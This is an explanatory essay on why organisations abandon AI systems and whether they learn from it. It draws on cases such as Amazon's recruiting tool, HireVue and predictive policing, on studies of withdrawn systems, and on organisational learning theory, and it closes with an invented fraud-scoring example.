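# How Institutions Learn or Fail to Learn from Abandoned AI Deployments

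## What counts as an abandoned AI system

An organisation abandons an AI system when it decides to stop building or using it. Companies, police forces, welfare agencies and software vendors have all done so, some after a scandal or a court order, others because the software worked badly or cost too much. Researchers have only recently begun to study these decisions as a subject of their own, and much about them remains unclear because organisations seldom explain them in public. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an organisation has abandoned a system at all. It is also hard to tell whether the organisation learned anything, in the sense of changing a rule, routine or record that will outlast the people involved.

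### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to review job applicants' résumés and pick out the best, according to five people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The team worked in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering hub and grew to around a dozen people. It built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much like product ratings on Amazon's website. One of the five people said the hope was to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those candidates.

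By 2015 Amazon knew that its résumé-scoring models favoured men for software developer and other technical jobs. The models had learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. They gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's" (as in "women's chess club captain") and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but they could still use other proxies for gender. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared and favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

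Amazon's hiring tool was not only biased. Because of problems with the underlying data, it also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. By early 2017, executives had lost hope in the project and Amazon had disbanded the team.

Retellings can oversimplify why a system was abandoned. In *AI Debris*, a paper about what AI systems leave behind after their withdrawal, Frimpong (2026) attributes Amazon's decision to abandon the project to its inability to correct the gender bias reliably. Dastin's sources described a project that barely worked, with bias as one defect among several. The first account supports the useful advice to check training data for bias, while the second suggests a more discouraging lesson, that the data could not support the task.

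Little else is publicly known. Amazon declined to comment on the tool's difficulties and said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Frimpong notes that there is no independent audit, no published post-mortem (a written review of what went wrong), and no verified account of how Amazon's résumé screening or its recruiters' judgement changed after exposure to the tool's rankings. Any claim that the tool affected later hiring is therefore an inference, as Frimpong concedes while using the case as an illustration.

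Amazon kept pursuing automated screening. One of Dastin's sources said that a "much-watered down version" of the tool was still used for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. In December 2022 the recruiting site ERE (2022) discussed a leaked 2021 Amazon paper that the news site Recode had reported on. The paper described a newer system that selected applicants whose résumés resembled those of high-performing employees. According to the paper, the system's precision was comparable to that of the manual process, and there was no evidence of adverse impact, meaning disproportionate rejection of a protected group.

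Then in April 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a hiring product for other companies, in *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). Its AI agents interview candidates by voice and score them. TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent* reports an AWS vice president as saying that the company based the product on its own AI hiring systems. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* describes the assessments as informed by decades of Amazon's hiring data and does not mention the 2014 tool. Reliance on past hiring data is roughly what went wrong with that tool. Amazon may well have dealt with the problem since, but outsiders cannot tell whether the builders of the newer systems ever read an account of the old one.

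### The basic terms

An AI system is software that predicts, scores, classifies or generates content to support or replace human work. This includes older programs that run on hand-written rules, which researchers who collect cases count alongside machine learning because both can wrongly cut someone's benefits. Deployment is the use of a system on real cases or by real users, and a pilot is a deployment limited in time or scale.

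Organisations use the word "pilot" loosely. After a four-year "pilot", Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to stop using a tool that predicted child maltreatment, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against harmful algorithms.

Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, for whatever reason. Withdrawal is the abandonment of a system already in use. Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool, but this was a withdrawal only if recruiters consulted the tool's rankings when choosing whom to hire. The company says they never evaluated anyone with it, in which case Amazon abandoned an experiment.

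### Does the reason matter?

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define abandonment. Johnson and colleagues count a decision as abandonment only when the people with authority over an algorithm stop developing, deploying or using it because of the harm it does or might do. They include decisions never to build a proposed system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, count any organisational decision to stop, whatever the reason, and use a separate term, "non-development", for decisions never to build.

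The narrower definition suits Johnson and colleagues, who wanted to understand how patients, tenants, students and advocacy groups get a harmful system switched off. They distinguish abandonment from repair, in which the owner fixes the system and keeps it running. Critics of police facial recognition, for instance, may not want a more accurate version, and a definition based on harm allows for that objection.

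The weakness of the harm-based definition is that it depends on why an organisation abandoned a system, which the organisation may not disclose. Amazon's tool qualifies if the company dropped it for bias, but much less clearly if the company dropped it because its recommendations were close to random. Only Amazon's executives know how much each reason mattered. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that few owners published their reasons, and they suspected unstated ones, such as pressure from shareholders.

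The broader definition is better for studying how institutions learn. In a survey by Chappidi and Singh, one practitioner described a system for detecting fraudulent cryptocurrency users that the team abandoned during model training, after trouble labelling the data and establishing which users were fraudulent. The practitioner reported no ethical objection or outside pressure. The next team to attempt something similar would still benefit from hearing about this attempt, but a collection limited to cases of harm would omit it.

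Non-development is also worth keeping as a separate category, because an organisation that turned down a proposal, whether its reasoning was good or bad, has no experience of building or running the system to look back on.

### Near relations of abandonment

An organisation that pauses an AI system intends to restart it, but from outside a pause can look exactly like abandonment, sometimes for years. Chappidi and Singh describe several revivals, including one in Malta, which halted its "Safe City" video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Many of the practitioners they surveyed also expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects, given "more time" or more staff. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions under which they would revisit a system. Doing so would also make clear, at the time, whether the organisation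 has paused the system or abandoned it.

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version, so the software stays in use. A system is abandoned when no version of it is still used to make the decisions, as happened in Arkansas. The state had introduced an algorithm that cut the hours of home care many disabled people received, and one of them asked officials to turn it off and return to assessment by humans. That change took three years and a state court's ruling.

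Replacement by a newer model is harder to classify. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and several hundred US hospitals deployed it. After independent investigators found flaws, Epic released a second version with completely different inputs and a different target variable (what the model predicts), and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Hardly anything of the first model can have survived, but Johnson and colleagues class this as repair because they define abandonment as giving up a type of automation altogether. That rule is sensible for sorting cases, but under it an organisation can retire one failed model after another without any of them being recorded as abandoned.

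Governments can also ban a system before anyone has used it. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the city of Somerville, which forbade its employees to use facial recognition. This ban is closer to non-development than to withdrawal. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid was already using facial recognition when the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, barred it from doing so for five years. Its case is a withdrawal, even though it was forced, because the company had its own use of the technology to learn from.

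Quiet disuse happens when staff stop opening a tool or work around it, but nobody decides to end it and the contract and software stay in place. Some drivers for Amazon covered the AI cameras in their vehicles with stickers, which stopped those cameras recording but did not end the programme. Disuse becomes abandonment only when someone with authority confirms it. Until then there is no end date or stated reason, and nobody has cause to hold a review.

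The end of a pilot doesn't show that a system was abandoned, because a pilot can end when an institution decides to expand the system. London's Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from fixed cameras in the borough of Croydon for six months. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests. The force then announced that it would bring the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

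### Cases on the boundary

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chappidi and Singh do not count the episode as a true abandonment because the system stopped in one place and carried on in another. Press reports from the time show a more complicated sequence, in which Uber first halted its tests nationwide and Arizona's governor ordered the company off the state's roads indefinitely. In May, Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported that the company would not return to Arizona whatever federal investigators concluded, and that it hoped to restart in Pittsburgh that summer. Pittsburgh's mayor insisted that the investigation finish first. Testing resumed there in December, nine months after the crash (Sherman, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further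 Testing*).

Johnson and colleagues resolve the same difficulty the other way for PredPol, a program that forecast where crime would occur. They count it as abandoned because at least one of the dozens of US police departments that used it dropped it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling it.

The two rules conflict only if a product must be either abandoned or in use everywhere at once. The word "abandoned" is clearer when it applies to one organisation's deployment in a particular place. By that definition, Uber withdrew from Arizona and paused in Pittsburgh, and the Los Angeles police withdrew a system that its vendor never abandoned. The definition also shows who holds the experience, since the police department knows why it stopped, while the vendor and its remaining customers may not want to hear the reasons.

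HireVue, a US company that sells video interviews to employers, is a different kind of hard case because it removed only part of its system. Its software had scored job applicants partly on their facial expressions. On 12 January 2021, the company announced that new assessment models would no longer use visual analysis (Zuloaga, 2021, *Industry leadership*). HireVue's research had found that for most jobs the visual data correlated far less with performance than other elements did, and that it added little once software could analyse language well. The company continued to score what applicants said.

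Outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision. EPIC (2021), a privacy advocacy group, pointed out that it had filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission a year earlier, and that the company had acknowledged the public outcry. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the removal to March 2020, about ten months before the announcement. No public evidence shows how much each factor mattered.

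A discarded feature counts as an abandoned AI system if it did a job that people could describe, and object to, separately from the rest of the product. HireVue's reading of traits from faces qualifies because it was a distinct task with its own data and critics, and HireVue stopped doing it. Chappidi and Singh leave HireVue out of their cases because the product came back with a feature changed, which is reasonable if the unit is the whole product. Counting the feature separately keeps a vendor's published reason for giving up a technique in the record, and such reasons are rare.

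### When stopping is the right result

An abandoned AI system has not necessarily failed. Chappidi and Singh call abandonment "not inherently negative or positive" because it can spare people a system that does not function, but can also deprive them of a well-designed one that would have helped them. Judging whether a system worked is therefore separate from judging whether the organisation was right to stop. In their survey, some practitioners described systems that their organisations continued with but, in the respondents' view, should have abandoned.

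A pilot tests whether an idea works, so it succeeds even if it shows that the idea doesn't and the organisation stops. For example, one survey respondent's team gave up on using language models for a research task when evaluation showed that a colleague's favoured method was not scientifically rigorous. This depends on someone having decided beforehand what a poor result would look like. Otherwise, a disappointing pilot can run for years or end for reasons unrelated to its results.

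On this view, Amazon's tool was a respectable experiment. The company noticed the bias within about a year, tried to fix it, and shut the project down when the results stayed poor, but it did not publish those results.

### Who might learn

Several kinds of institution could learn from an abandoned AI system. A public agency can find out which tasks, data and contracts to refuse next time. A vendor sees the same product in many places, so it could use one customer's cancellation to anticipate the next. AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models, could discover which faults their testing missed. Auditors could discover which of their checks a bad system had passed. These institutions do not have equal reason to learn. When the courts found Arkansas's use of its care algorithm illegal, the state paid the whole $460,000 settlement to three plaintiffs, and interRAI, the organisation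 that had developed the algorithm, paid none of it.

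## Why AI systems are withdrawn

Since 2020, researchers have built three sizeable collections of cases in which organisations abandoned AI systems, and the reasons they found depend heavily on their sources. News reports and court records mostly concern systems that harmed someone, while developers who answer researchers' questions mostly describe poor data, tight budgets and models that did not work.

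### Cancelled government systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of these collections, covers only automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab in the UK asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They did this between February and September 2020, so the collection predates the chatbots that governments have bought since.

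The team found 61 systems, 32 of them in policing and law and 12 in the administration of welfare and benefits. Governments used 31 of the 61 before cancelling them. They cancelled nine more after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition. The researchers warned that some police forces may have tried the technology through outside companies before the ban.

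Redden and colleagues recorded every factor they could find behind each decision, an average of about 2.4 per system. The most common was doubt among officials or politicians about whether the system worked (31 cases), followed by criticism or protest by civil society groups (26), critical media investigations (24) and legal action (19). Less common were government concerns about privacy, fairness or bias (13), critical reviews by official bodies (12), political intervention (8), and problems with procurement or ownership (6). In three cases a company stopped offering the product, and five cases had some other cause.

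This list includes both reasons for dropping a tool, such as an official's doubts about its accuracy, and ways for those reasons to reach someone with the power to act, such as a newspaper investigation. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether effectiveness mattered more than the media. "Legal action" is also broader than the term suggests. Nine of the 19 cases involved city councils passing bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, and the other ten involved lawsuits, formal complaints and similar proceedings.

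Outside pressure mattered most once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after implementation, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

The team also studied 12 systems in depth, four each in child welfare, fraud detection and policing. It hoped to interview two or three people with direct experience of each system, but for some it found nobody willing to talk and relied on published documents instead. It interviewed 23 people in all.

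The case studies differ greatly in how long it took to stop a bad system. Australia's automated system for finding welfare overpayments, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years. Michigan had a similar system for unemployment insurance. Officials in both places told people they owed money, left them to prove otherwise, and carried on despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, by contrast, invited an independent review during its trial of PRECOBS, a predictive policing program, and the review informed its decision not to go ahead.

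### From discovery to "death"

Redden and colleagues counted the factors behind each cancellation but did not set out a general order of events, which Johnson and colleagues tried to do. They drew cases from research articles, three incident databases (collections of reported harms), conversations with experts, and extra searches for countries outside the West. From these they chose 40 systems that critics had wanted to end. Owners had abandoned 24 and were still using the other 16. The researchers built a timeline of important events for each system, dated by month and year, and then compared the timelines.

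The researchers chose cases partly based on how much public information was available, and stopped adding more once new cases no longer produced new themes. The 24 out of 40 is therefore not a success rate for campaigns. Including systems that survived is still an advantage, because cancelled systems alone cannot show what was different about the ones that stayed.

Johnson and colleagues divided the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and "death". The phases can repeat or overlap, and some cases skip one.

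In the discovery phase, people learn either that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh, for example, experimented with a predictive policing program for over a year before a public report revealed it.

If critics can use the system themselves, they then try to diagnose the problem by feeding it test cases and measuring the output. They usually cannot do this with a government system that only officials operate, so they have to find other evidence. In Missouri, legal aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, so that they could estimate the effects of a proposed care algorithm before the state introduced it. In Pittsburgh, students at Carnegie Mellon University used a public records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing with the program.

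Dissemination means bringing criticism to more people. After the Associated Press published a story about Oregon's child maltreatment tool, a US senator immediately asked the state's human services department about racial bias. Within two weeks, the department decided to stop using the tool.

In the dialogue phase, owners answer their critics or fail to. After an Instagram user posted about harmful advice from Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, a vice-president of the association publicly accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after an outcry. When users began testing whether Twitter's image-cropping algorithm was racially biased, the company said at once that it was working on the problem, and it later dropped the algorithm. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who dealt with a complaint privately were less likely to fix or abandon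 the system. Handling a complaint privately also leaves everyone else unaware of what the owner has promised.

The owner may repair the system, leave it unchanged or abandon it voluntarily, or a court, regulator or legislature may force the owner to stop using it. Owners abandoned most of the withdrawn systems voluntarily. The process took much longer, often several years, when critics relied on existing law. In Idaho, the lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before winning a settlement.

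"Death" covers what happens after the owner switches the system off. Most owners did not review the decisions they had made with it. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody re-screened rejected résumés or reopened closed child welfare investigations. Exceptions included the UK exam boards, which replaced algorithm-adjusted A-level grades with grades from teachers. Leaving old decisions unreviewed is unfair to the people affected, and the organisation never finds out how many were wrong, which is probably the most useful thing it could learn.

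Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms built into a bureaucracy, where officials had to find another way of doing the work. Publicity also seemed to speed up withdrawal. These patterns are plausible, but they are hard to separate in 40 hand-picked cases. A faulty chatbot is visible to its users and easy to test, complain about online and switch off, so it is unclear which of these features hastened its withdrawal.

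The bigger limitation is that the six phases cover only withdrawals forced by outsiders and omit cases where a team abandons a system after reviewing its own results.

### What developers report

Chappidi and Singh looked for abandoned AI systems in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records how each system's owner responded, using words such as "termination", "withdrawal" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 that did not concern an AI system or did not end in abandonment, which left 91 cases, or about 4% of the repository.

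They also ran an anonymous online survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, recruiting through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. Of the 36 people who completed it, they excluded eight who had not worked on AI systems. The remaining 28 described 12 abandoned systems and five more that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

Chappidi and Singh sorted the causes in both sets of cases into the same six categories, and a case could fall into several. In four rows of the repository column, the number in the paper's text differs from the one in its summary table, so both appear here.

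| Factor | Repository cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 9 |

Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, appear in 89% of the repository cases and 18% of the survey cases. Problems in development, such as unusable data or poor model performance, appear in at most 29% of the repository cases and 82% of the survey cases. All three survey respondents who mentioned ethical concerns also reported problems in development, so ethics was never the only cause in these cases.

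The survey cases are often mundane. One team was trying to identify high-risk labour operations, which involved finding fishing vessels that broke the rules. It stopped while still defining the problem because it could not easily get confirmed examples of offending vessels to check its results against. The respondent thought news reports or official lists of illegal fishing might have worked instead.

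Public cases give a skewed picture of why AI systems are withdrawn, for at least two reasons. Systems usually enter incident databases because they caused a controversy, and reporters can see complaints and lawsuits much more easily than budgets or staff shortages. Even a detailed account of a public case may therefore omit a cause that everyone on the project knew about. Someone who learned only from these cases would reasonably invest in bias audits and privacy reviews, which are worth having but won't help a team that cannot label its data or afford to maintain its model.

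The survey is tiny and self-selected, so its 82% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI projects that fail in development. But chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the survey and the repository. If the 17 cases were a random sample, the true share with ethical concerns could plausibly be between about 4% and 43%, which is still less than half the repository's figure. Self-selection is harder to deal with because it could bias the result in either direction. People whose employers were in the middle of a scandal may have stayed away, making the survey's figure too low. But researchers who study responsible AI probably attract respondents who care about ethics more than most developers do, which would make the low figure more striking.

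A more serious problem with the comparison is that the projects ended at different stages. Owners had deployed 77 of the 91 repository systems before abandoning them, but only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey, a chatbot to help people apply for public assistance, had been deployed. A system that nobody has used has had little opportunity to harm anyone, so early abandonments would involve fewer ethical concerns even if all of them were public. Ethical concerns may therefore matter almost as much in withdrawals after deployment as the repository cases suggest. Testing this would require a good number of systems that organisations deployed and then withdrew without publicity, which none of the three collections has.

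Redden and colleagues' results also suggest some caution about the repository figures. Their cases were mostly public too, yet they recorded doubts about effectiveness in half of them, far more than the share of repository cases with development problems. This may be partly because they studied governments rather than companies, and because the two teams defined their categories differently. But many systems remembered as unfair may also have worked poorly, as Amazon's hiring tool did, so that whoever coded the case had to decide which problem to record.

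Three of the five systems that organisations kept going had the same sort of development problems as the abandoned projects, so such problems evidently do not necessarily make an organisation stop. One of the five summarised press material about Congress and policy, and another was meant to detect disease outbreaks. In a third case, the developer warned that a language model extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most respondents said that their organisations had no specific process for deciding whether to abandon a system. These are the respondents' judgements, and their employers may have had good reasons to continue.

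### How often companies abandon AI projects

None of these collections can be used to estimate how common abandonment is, because nobody knows how many systems there were to begin with. Company surveys are one attempt to measure it. The best-known figure comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which reports that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production (regular use), up from 17% a year earlier.

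S&P Global surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024. They were mid-level and senior staff in IT and other business departments in North America and Europe, according to an earlier summary by S&P Global (2025). On average, they estimated that their organisations abandoned 46% of proof-of-concept projects (small trials to see whether an idea works) before production. The 42% is a share of companies, while the 46% is an average share of projects, and both depend on one employee's estimate for each organisation.

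News reports often confuse the two measures. In November 2026, *Кладовище проектів штучного інтелекту поступово збільшується* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the growing number of abandoned AI projects, reported that companies abandon 42% of their AI initiatives. That figure happens to be close to the correct one, but the same mistake a year earlier would have given 17%, which would have been badly wrong unless the average company had really scrapped so few of its projects.

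The jump from 17% to 42% may also overstate the change, because these figures count only companies that scrapped most of their projects. A modest general rise in abandoned projects could push many companies past the halfway mark. S&P Global attributes the increase to companies rushing into generative AI, which is plausible, but it did not ask respondents why particular projects ended. It found that organisations with lower failure rates weighed more factors when choosing projects. At these organisations, 54% of respondents considered whether the necessary data was available, compared with 42% at organisations with higher failure rates. A fifth of respondents said that a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled. Bias and fairness were among the less common worries about generative AI, which is closer to the findings of the practitioner survey than to those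 of the incident database.

For 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that organisations had terminated 26% of their AI initiatives on average. This is much lower than the two earlier figures but not comparable with them, because it covers initiatives from the previous 12 months, many of which were unfinished and might still fail. In energy and utilities, the industry the article covered, companies had terminated 34% of initiatives and successfully deployed 37%, leaving 29% with no clear outcome. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) similarly reported that many initiatives were stuck in limited deployment.

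Orgvue (2026) used yet another measure, reporting that 35% of organisations had seen AI projects fail and another 43% had projects stuck in pilot. These figures seem to include any company with such a project, however many of its other projects succeeded. Orgvue also sells organisational planning software, so it has a commercial interest in companies feeling that they need to plan better.

The energy figures are the only ones here that separate withdrawal after deployment from earlier abandonment. Companies terminated 34% of their initiatives, and the ones they had already deployed made up 9% of all initiatives. About a quarter of the terminated projects had therefore reached deployment, compared with 85% of Chappidi and Singh's repository cases. Energy companies may not be typical, but if other industries are at all similar, most abandoned corporate AI projects end before anyone outside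 the company could have noticed them.

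## What it means for an institution to learn

When a company abandons an AI project, somebody inside usually knows why, even if the project ended too early for outsiders to notice. Whether the company has learned anything depends on what happens to that knowledge afterwards. Researchers have studied how organisations learn for decades, and most would want more evidence than a manager's announcement that lessons have been learned.

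### Learning, memory and routines

In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, which restates ideas they first published in 1978, Argyris and Schön argue that an organisation has learned if a member investigates a problem on its behalf, the investigation changes how its members work, and its records or procedures preserve the change. This answers an old objection that only people can learn, so "organisational learning" just means learning by individuals who happen to work in the same place. Argyris and Schön reply that a group becomes an organisation when it can make collective decisions, give individuals authority to act in its name, and say who is a member, so one person can then investigate for the whole group.

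Argyris and Schön use the term "theory-in-use" for the ideas that guide an organisation's behaviour, which may differ from its stated policy. A police force that publishes principles for responsible AI and then buys software exactly as before has learned nothing in their sense.

In *Organizational Learning*, a review of earlier research, Levitt and March (1988) wrote that organisations learn by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Routines include rules, forms, procedures and technologies, as well as the shared beliefs that support or contradict the formal rules. A routine does not depend on who carries it out, so it can outlast the people whose experience produced it. Newcomers learn the routine without its history, so a procurement officer might follow a rule against buying a certain kind of software without knowing that such software once cut off people's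 benefits. This is efficient, but an officer who doesn't know a rule's purpose has little reason to defend it.

Individuals can learn without their employer learning anything. Argyris and Schön describe new understanding that is held only by a few "carriers" and disappears when they leave. They say this often happens in software companies because staff change jobs frequently. For example, a data scientist who discovers why a fraud model cannot work may take that knowledge to their next employer.

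Change alone isn't learning either. When demand for a firm's product falls and its staff become careless, Argyris and Schön call the change deterioration. They also exclude disputes that one faction wins through greater power, because neither side is likely to understand the conflict any better afterwards. This matters for AI systems because courts and regulators have forced some withdrawals. A department that obeys a court order has learned only if its staff also work out why the court objected and apply the answer to the department's other systems.

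A written lesson may also have no effect. The usual account of organisational memory comes from a 1991 paper by Walsh and Ungson. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) quotes its definition of memory as information from an organisation's past that people can bring "to bear on present decisions". By this definition, a report that nobody can find when the next purchase comes up is not memory. Walsh and Ungson thought that organisations store such information in individuals' recollections, which employees take with them when they leave, and in four places that remain: the organisation's culture, its ways of turning inputs into outputs, its structure, and its physical workplace.

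Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at firms with several sites in German-speaking Europe. Firms with more standardised procedures had better organisational memory, and codification (writing knowledge down and storing it where others can find it) accounted for all of that relationship. The survey cannot show that codification caused the better memory, but the result is a reason to write things down. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* describes going further by changing the work process or the product itself, so that employees have less to read and remember. For AI systems, this could mean a purchasing form that nobody can submit without test results.

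### Correcting a method or changing a goal

In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects its methods, and perhaps its assumptions about what works, but keeps the values and standards by which it judges success. In double-loop learning, it changes those values and standards too. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns the heating on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Double-loop learning would be like a thermostat that could question whether 68 degrees was the right setting.

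Argyris thought that the great majority of learning in organisations was single-loop. He believed people find it much harder to correct an error when doing so would call a goal into question or get someone into trouble. He described a large newspaper whose top managers competed bitterly with one another and believed that a tighter financial information system would help. A year after the newspaper installed one, some errors had disappeared, but the system hid the more difficult ones. The managers who had been most opposed to tackling the rivalry admitted that the system had made it harder to address. This is only one case, and Argyris, who advised the newspaper, used it to support his own theory. It is still a plausible warning for any agency that hopes to solve a problem by replacing one piece of software with another.

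Double-loop learning isn't always better than single-loop learning. Argyris and Schön accept that an organisation's new values may be worse than its old ones, and some faults need only a technical correction. They claim that an organisation cannot judge whether its goals are desirable by single-loop learning alone.

### What has to go right

An institution learns something useful from a withdrawn AI system only if its staff notice the failure, record it, explain it correctly and change a rule based on that explanation, and the changed rule stays in force after they leave. The same steps apply to learning from successes. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

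Staff may not notice a failure, because what counts as failure depends on the target. Officials who judge a fraud score by how much money it leads them to demand from claimants could count thousands of mistaken demands as a success. Levitt and March observe that supporters of a policy tend to blame its failure on the organisation not pursuing it vigorously enough. Senior managers are also poorly placed to see what is wrong. According to Argyris, they rely on abstract figures that leave out how the results came about, and subordinates who expect unfair treatment may withhold or falsify what they report.

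Much experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much. Levitt and March add that organisations treat some outcomes as irrelevant to future decisions, as when a company never compares an investment's projected returns with its actual returns. Managers can also declare that an exception to the rules sets no precedent. An agency could settle a claim over one faulty algorithm on those terms and leave its other algorithms unchanged.

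Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misidentified what caused the outcome. In Argyris and Schön's example, managers introduce a policy, see profits rise and credit the policy, when the market may simply have improved. Such mistakes are more likely when an institution has few cases to learn from, and arguments about legal liability can make the cause even harder to identify. Anyone who blames the failure of Amazon's hiring tool on gender bias alone is probably making this mistake.

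Superstitious learning can also happen when none of the available options would have succeeded. Levitt and March point out that an organisation in this position keeps changing its routines in search of one that works. If an agency's data cannot predict who will commit fraud, for example, every vendor's prediction product will fail, and after each cancellation officials may conclude that they chose the wrong vendor.

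Even a correct explanation may not lead to a new rule. Argyris and Schön cite research on lessons that stay within one situation or group and never reach the rest of the organisation. Experience with an old method can also hinder learning. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation does well enough with an inferior procedure that it never gets enough practice with a better one to benefit from it. Investigators who have worked for years from a ranked list of suspects will probably do worse at first without it, and their managers may decide that they need another list.

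Finally, organisations forget what they have learned. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, so an organisation's total past output greatly overstates how much of its learning has lasted. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used National Archives records to re-examine American wartime shipbuilding and found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had. The speed of forgetting is therefore disputed, and skill in building ships is quite different from a rule about buying software.

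For withdrawn AI systems, a bigger problem may be that nobody thinks to look for the lesson. Levitt and March note that people more easily retrieve routines that they have used recently and often, and that belong to their own part of the organisation. An agency might buy a fraud-scoring system once in ten years, and the officials who buy the next one may work in a different department from those who cancelled the last.

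### An invented example

Suppose an agency pays housing benefit to 100,000 people and buys software that scores each of them for fraud. The software labels 5,000 people "high risk". Staff check all of them, plus a random tenth of everyone else. The score is useless, because 5% of people have committed fraud whether or not they have the label. Newspapers report that the agency has accused innocent families, and the agency switches the software off. In an internal memo, it blames the vendor's poor model. The agency then buys a similar score from another vendor and leaves the "high risk" labels in its files.

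Those files now contain 250 frauds among the 5,000 people with the label, a rate of 5%, and 475 among the other 95,000, a rate of 0.5%, because staff checked only 9,500 of them. If the new vendor builds its software from these files and treats everyone without a recorded fraud as honest, people with the label will appear ten times as likely to commit fraud. The new software will tend to select the same people as the old one, and staff will keep checking them more than anyone else.

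The agency noticed the failure only with help from the press. It recorded the failure in a memo, but its explanation was incomplete. The vendor's model was poor, but the agency had never compared the score with its own random checks, which would have exposed the problem. It also overlooked that its records would mislead any vendor. The agency changed no rules, so it had nothing to preserve. It has replaced a supplier but has not learned as an institution, even if some of its staff understand exactly what went wrong.

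The agency would have learned something if it had changed its rules. A new policy of buying only from large vendors would count as learning for Levitt and March, whose definition includes learning bad lessons, but it would be superstitious learning. Deleting the old labels and requiring every scoring system to outperform random checks before the agency buys it would be single-loop learning, because the agency would still aim to catch fraud by ranking claimants. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether catching fraud was the right aim. Officials might discover that most wrong payments came from a confusing form, and start judging the agency by the share of payments it got right.

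### What a system leaves behind

The leftover labels are an example of what Frimpong calls AI debris, the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that still influence an organisation after it stops using the system. Debris differs from technical debt, the maintenance problems that developers create by taking shortcuts, because engineers can fix technical debt while the software is running. Frimpong distinguishes six types of debris and gives a question for identifying each. The last column of the table below applies them to the invented agency.

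| Type | Question to ask | Possible example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? | Eligible people are afraid to apply |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | The agency and the first vendor refer complaints to each other |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | Investigators no longer know how to choose cases |
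| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | The "high risk" labels remain |
| Procedural | Do work processes still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Staff must enter a risk grade to close a case |
| Equity | Do particular people still suffer unresolved harm from past decisions? | Families are still in debt after losing benefits |

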